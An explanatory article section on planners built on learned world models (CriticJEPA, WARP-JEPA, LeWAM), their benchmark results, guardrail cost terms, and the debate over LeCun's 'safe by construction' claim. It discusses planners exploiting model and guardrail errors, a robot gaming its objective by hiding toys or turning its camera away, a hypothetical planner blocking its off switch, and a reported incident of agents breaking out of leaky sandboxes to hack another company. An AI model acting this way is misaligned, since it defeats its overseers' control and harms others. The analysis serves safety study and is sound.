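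The planner can also improve the proposals with a few steps of gradient descent. To limit exploitation, it minimises

J(a) = C(a) + (λ/d) · ‖a − a_prop‖²

where C is the predicted cost, a_prop is the original proposal, d is the number of values in the plan and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the proposal. The table gives success rates averaged over three separately trained world models per row.

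| Task | Levels | Gradient search | One proposal | Best of many proposals | Fewer proposals, five gradient steps each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 3 | 68% | 45% | 79% | 89% |
| Push-T | 2 | 43% | 35% | 52% | 57% |
| Push-T | 3 | 9% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 49% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Four rooms | 3 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In AntMaze, the version with five gradient steps needed one twenty-sixth of the computation of the original search. Comparing predicted outcomes clearly helped there, since taking the policy's first suggestion worked less than half the time. In the cube and four-room tasks, the first suggestion always worked, so a learned recipe did as well as any planner could. However, that recipe used the world model's representations and, at the upper levels, its predictions to set subgoals.

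WARP-JEPA instead trains its proposing networks to generate 32 candidate plans at the top level, using two losses. One penalizes the plans' predicted cost, and the other penalizes the distance between the recorded actions and the closest plan. With two-level models, this training raised the success rate from 41% to 65% in Push-T, from 45% to 79% in AntMaze, from 48% to 74% with the cube and from 83% to 100% in the four rooms.

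Li and colleagues also took the combination apart, using a simpler proposing network in Push-T:

- When the world model chose among 32 random plans, the agent completed none of 150 tasks.
- With a single proposal from the network, it completed 19%.
- With the average of 32 proposals, it completed 28%. Averaging a plan that goes left around an obstacle with one that goes right can produce a plan that runs into it.
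- When the world model chose the best of 32 proposals, it completed 48%.

Neither part was much use alone, and a good proposer can't make up for a bad model. In Push-T with four levels, where the top-level steps are probably too coarse, every planner succeeded in about 1% of attempts or fewer.

In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) went further and trained the encoder, world model and policy together. During planning, the policy suggests a few actions, the world model predicts the state they lead to, and the policy suggests the next actions from that state. The planner then refines the plans with gradient descent and picks the best. The method succeeded in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. On four of the tasks, it averaged 52.5 plans a second, compared with 1.6.

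Much of that lead probably comes from the policy, which succeeded in 86.7% of attempts on average across four tasks without any search. In Push-T, planning added about 15 percentage points. Most of the tests also set goals only 25 time steps away. In one task, hanging a tool on a stand, an agent that did nothing succeeded 23% of the time. With goals 100 steps away, average success across four tasks fell to 46%, still far above LeWorldModel's 11%.

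All the planning results for CriticJEPA, WARP-JEPA and LeWAM come from simulations. Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on a real robot, but the policy acted alone. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for a diffusion policy and 26 for π0.5. The best evidence that proposing and judging works on real robot arms is still *PILOT*, in which π0's suggestions helped a planner that used a world model.

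These systems are closer to the design in LeCun's 2022 paper, in which a policy suggests a starting plan for the planner to improve, than to either kind of agent on his slides, which separate agents that output actions from agents that plan. They also weaken the case for giving up learned recipes, because the planners worked best when a learned recipe determined which plans they considered.

Planning was supposed to let an agent find solutions that nobody had demonstrated, but relying on a policy learned from recordings makes this harder. The policy steers the search towards actions like those in the recordings, where the model is most reliable but new solutions are least likely. CriticJEPA solved 92% of a set of AntMaze tasks that the researchers created after finishing the method, but those tasks involved the same kind of maze navigation with new starting points and goals, and didn't require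 a new way of moving.

### Other ways to limit exploitation

An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately on the same task, for example from different random starting weights. Their predictions should agree where the data are plentiful. Suppose five models predict costs of 20, 22, 21, 19 and 23 for a familiar plan and 5, 2, 30, 8 and 25 for a strange one. The strange plan has the lower average, 14 against 21. If the planner adds the standard deviation to the average, the strange plan's cost rises to 25.3 and the familiar plan's to 22.4, so the planner picks the familiar one. Kurtland Chua and colleagues planned with an ensemble in 2018. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen if their data have the same gap. Using several models also multiplies the computation.

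Developers can instead penalise states or actions directly for being far from the training data. Caselli and colleagues similarly kept LeWorldModel's upper search close to recorded macro-actions. A strong penalty stops the planner from trying anything new, while a weak one lets it exploit the model, and the right strength may differ between tasks.

Errors have fewer steps to build up in short rollouts. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues trained policies on imagined rollouts that started from real recorded states and ran for only a few steps, rather than on whole attempts imagined from the beginning. A planner can also shorten its horizon, but then it needs good subgoals or an estimate of the value of everything beyond that horizon, and it can exploit errors in those too.

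The most direct way to fix the model's errors is to carry out the plan, see that the prediction was wrong and retrain the model on the result. This removes the errors that the planner exploits, but it is a poor way to learn about actions that nobody can undo.

### How a guardrail enters the cost

A guardrail objective gives a high cost to predicted states that the developers want the agent to avoid. On LeCun's slides, the planner applies guardrail costs to each predicted state along the way, and the task cost to the final one. In a hierarchy, each level has its own guardrails. Written as a formula, the planner minimises

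C(a) = C_task(ŝ[T]) + Σ w[i] · G[i](ŝ[t])

The sum runs over all guardrails i and all predicted steps t. G[i] measures how badly a predicted state violates guardrail i, and w[i] is that guardrail's weight.

Suppose a robot arm can bring someone a cup by a short path or a slower detour. The task cost, which includes the time taken, is 4 for the short path and 6 for the detour. The guardrail adds a fixed amount, called its weight, for every step at which the arm is within 30 centimetres of the person's face. This happens three times on the short path and never on the detour. With a weight of 10, the short path's total cost is 4 + 30 = 34, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 0.5, the total is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is less than 6, so the robot moves past the person's face. Developers can avoid choosing a weight by making the planner reject every plan that breaks the rule, but they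 then have to decide what the robot should do when no plan passes.

LeCun expects this design to make agents controllable. According to a session report, Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he considers such systems "safe by construction". His slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024) ask for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers of language models rely heavily on fine-tuning to make harmful outputs less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. A planner checks every plan it considers against its guardrails, including plans for goals that nobody thought of during development. The design in the 2022 paper also prevents the agent from changing its basic costs by learning.

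The design lets a developer add a rule or change its weight without retraining the world model. After an accident, investigators can also check whether the world model failed to predict the harm or the cost function failed to penalise it. These failures would be much harder to tell apart in a policy that outputs only actions.

But the slides show guardrails only in diagrams, without test results. H-JEPA, CriticJEPA, WARP-JEPA and LeWAM don't test them either. Their planning objectives measure distance to a goal and sometimes how far a plan departs from suggested actions, but none penalises harm. The safety claim therefore rests on reasoning about the design rather than on test results.

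### What a guardrail can miss

A planner applies its guardrails to predicted outcomes, so model exploitation affects the guardrails too. Suppose 90% of the possible plans are dangerous and are quicker than the safe ones. The world model correctly predicts the danger in 99% of the dangerous plans. If the planner considers 10 plans, 9 of which are dangerous, there is about a 9% chance that at least one dangerous plan passes the guardrail. If it considers 1,000 plans, about nine of the 900 dangerous ones will pass, and the planner will almost certainly choose one of them because they are quicker.

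These figures are invented, and real errors wouldn't be independent, but they show why a guardrail that works on 99% of plans may fail far more than 1% of the time when a planner searches through many plans. A policy that has learned from careful people would reduce this risk by proposing fewer dangerous plans. If only 5 of its 100 proposals were dangerous, the chance of at least one passing the guardrail would be about 5%.

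Rare harms may be missing from the model. Recordings of robots at work contain few serious accidents, and the proof that capable agents must contain a world model guarantees little about rare results. Even when the model has learned about a rare harm, returning only a single prediction can hide it. Suppose a movement has a 1% chance of injuring someone, and the developers have set the penalty for an injury at 1,000. The expected penalty is 10, which may be enough to make the planner choose another movement. But a single prediction will be at or very near the harmless outcome, so the guardrail penalty will be close to zero.

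A JEPA adds the risk that its encoder leaves out something the guardrail needs. LeCun wants encoders to ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable, but whether a detail is relevant depends on the guardrail. An encoder trained to predict how boxes move in a warehouse might leave out a puddle of oil on the floor, and no guardrail using that representation could keep a robot away from the oil.

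Developers also have to write each guardrail in a form that a computer can evaluate. This is fairly easy for a limit on the distance between a robot's arm and a person's face, if sensors can locate both. It is much harder for "don't mislead the customer" or "don't damage anything valuable". For these, developers would probably train a second network to recognise violations from the predicted representation. This network would make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and the planner could exploit them just as it exploits mistakes in the world model. Freezing the network would prevent the agent from changing the rule but wouldn't correct the mistakes.

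A badly written objective causes trouble even if every prediction is right, and a stronger planner can make the trouble worse. Suppose a household robot's objective is to minimize the number of toys its camera can see on the floor, plus a small penalty for each minute spent. A weak planner that only finds plans similar to its demonstrations will put the toys in their box. A stronger one will push them under the sofa because that is quicker. One that searches even more widely may turn the camera to the wall and leave the toys on the floor.

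A planner with a longer horizon could find more worrying plans. If someone switches the robot off, the toys stay on the floor, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch may have a lower predicted cost. This could happen without the robot wanting to survive. Developers can write a guardrail against interfering with the switch, but they have to anticipate this and every other harmful shortcut. Today's robot planners look only seconds ahead and move objects around a table, so this argument is about future planners. It matters for LeCun's proposal because he wants agents that plan over much longer periods.

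### The dispute over whether engineering is enough

LeCun regards these as engineering problems. Digital Watch reports that he compared the risk from AI to that from aeroplanes, which people control through careful engineering and regulation. In a debate covered by The Decoder, he likened guardrails to the social inhibitions humans have evolved. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in the same debate that AI systems could develop their own goals and deceive people. LeCun thought such scenarios were exaggerated. He said danger arises only when systems become autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan.

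That reply makes guardrails more important, because if an AI system becomes dangerous when it can plan well, LeCun is trying to build the kind of system for which safety matters most. The comparison with aeroplanes is reassuring about what patient engineering can achieve, but a planner, unlike a wing, may search for the conditions under which the engineers' calculations are wrong whenever those conditions lower its predicted cost. Even people's social inhibitions, which evolution had a very long time to shape, aren't fully reliable.

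LeCun gave a more specific reply after several incidents with language-model agents in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. In Seoul on October 12, he said that the incidents had mainly exposed defects in existing protections and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

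He has a good case about the sandboxes, because a sound one would have contained the agents whatever they were trying to do. But if the agents did exactly what people asked and still broke into another company's systems, the incident is also an example of a badly specified objective. A planning agent would have the same problem. It would minimize whatever cost function it was given, and its developers could leave out a prohibition as easily as OpenAI's staff could leave a gap in a sandbox.

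Some people who take the criticism seriously think the design can be repaired. One objection to LeCun's 2022 proposal is that it leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how to give the agent motives that people would want it to have. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might address this problem. LeCun, however, describes the design as safe without such changes.

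The most dependable protections may be those that don't require prediction. A motor that can't exceed a certain force limits the damage from a collision nobody foresaw. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, whether or not it would have predicted the result. Developers can use such limits with either a learned policy or a planner, so the limits don't favour either side of LeCun's argument. Fu and colleagues say that using LeWAM on physical robots requires independent safety mechanisms, even though the system has a world model that could predict the results of its actions.
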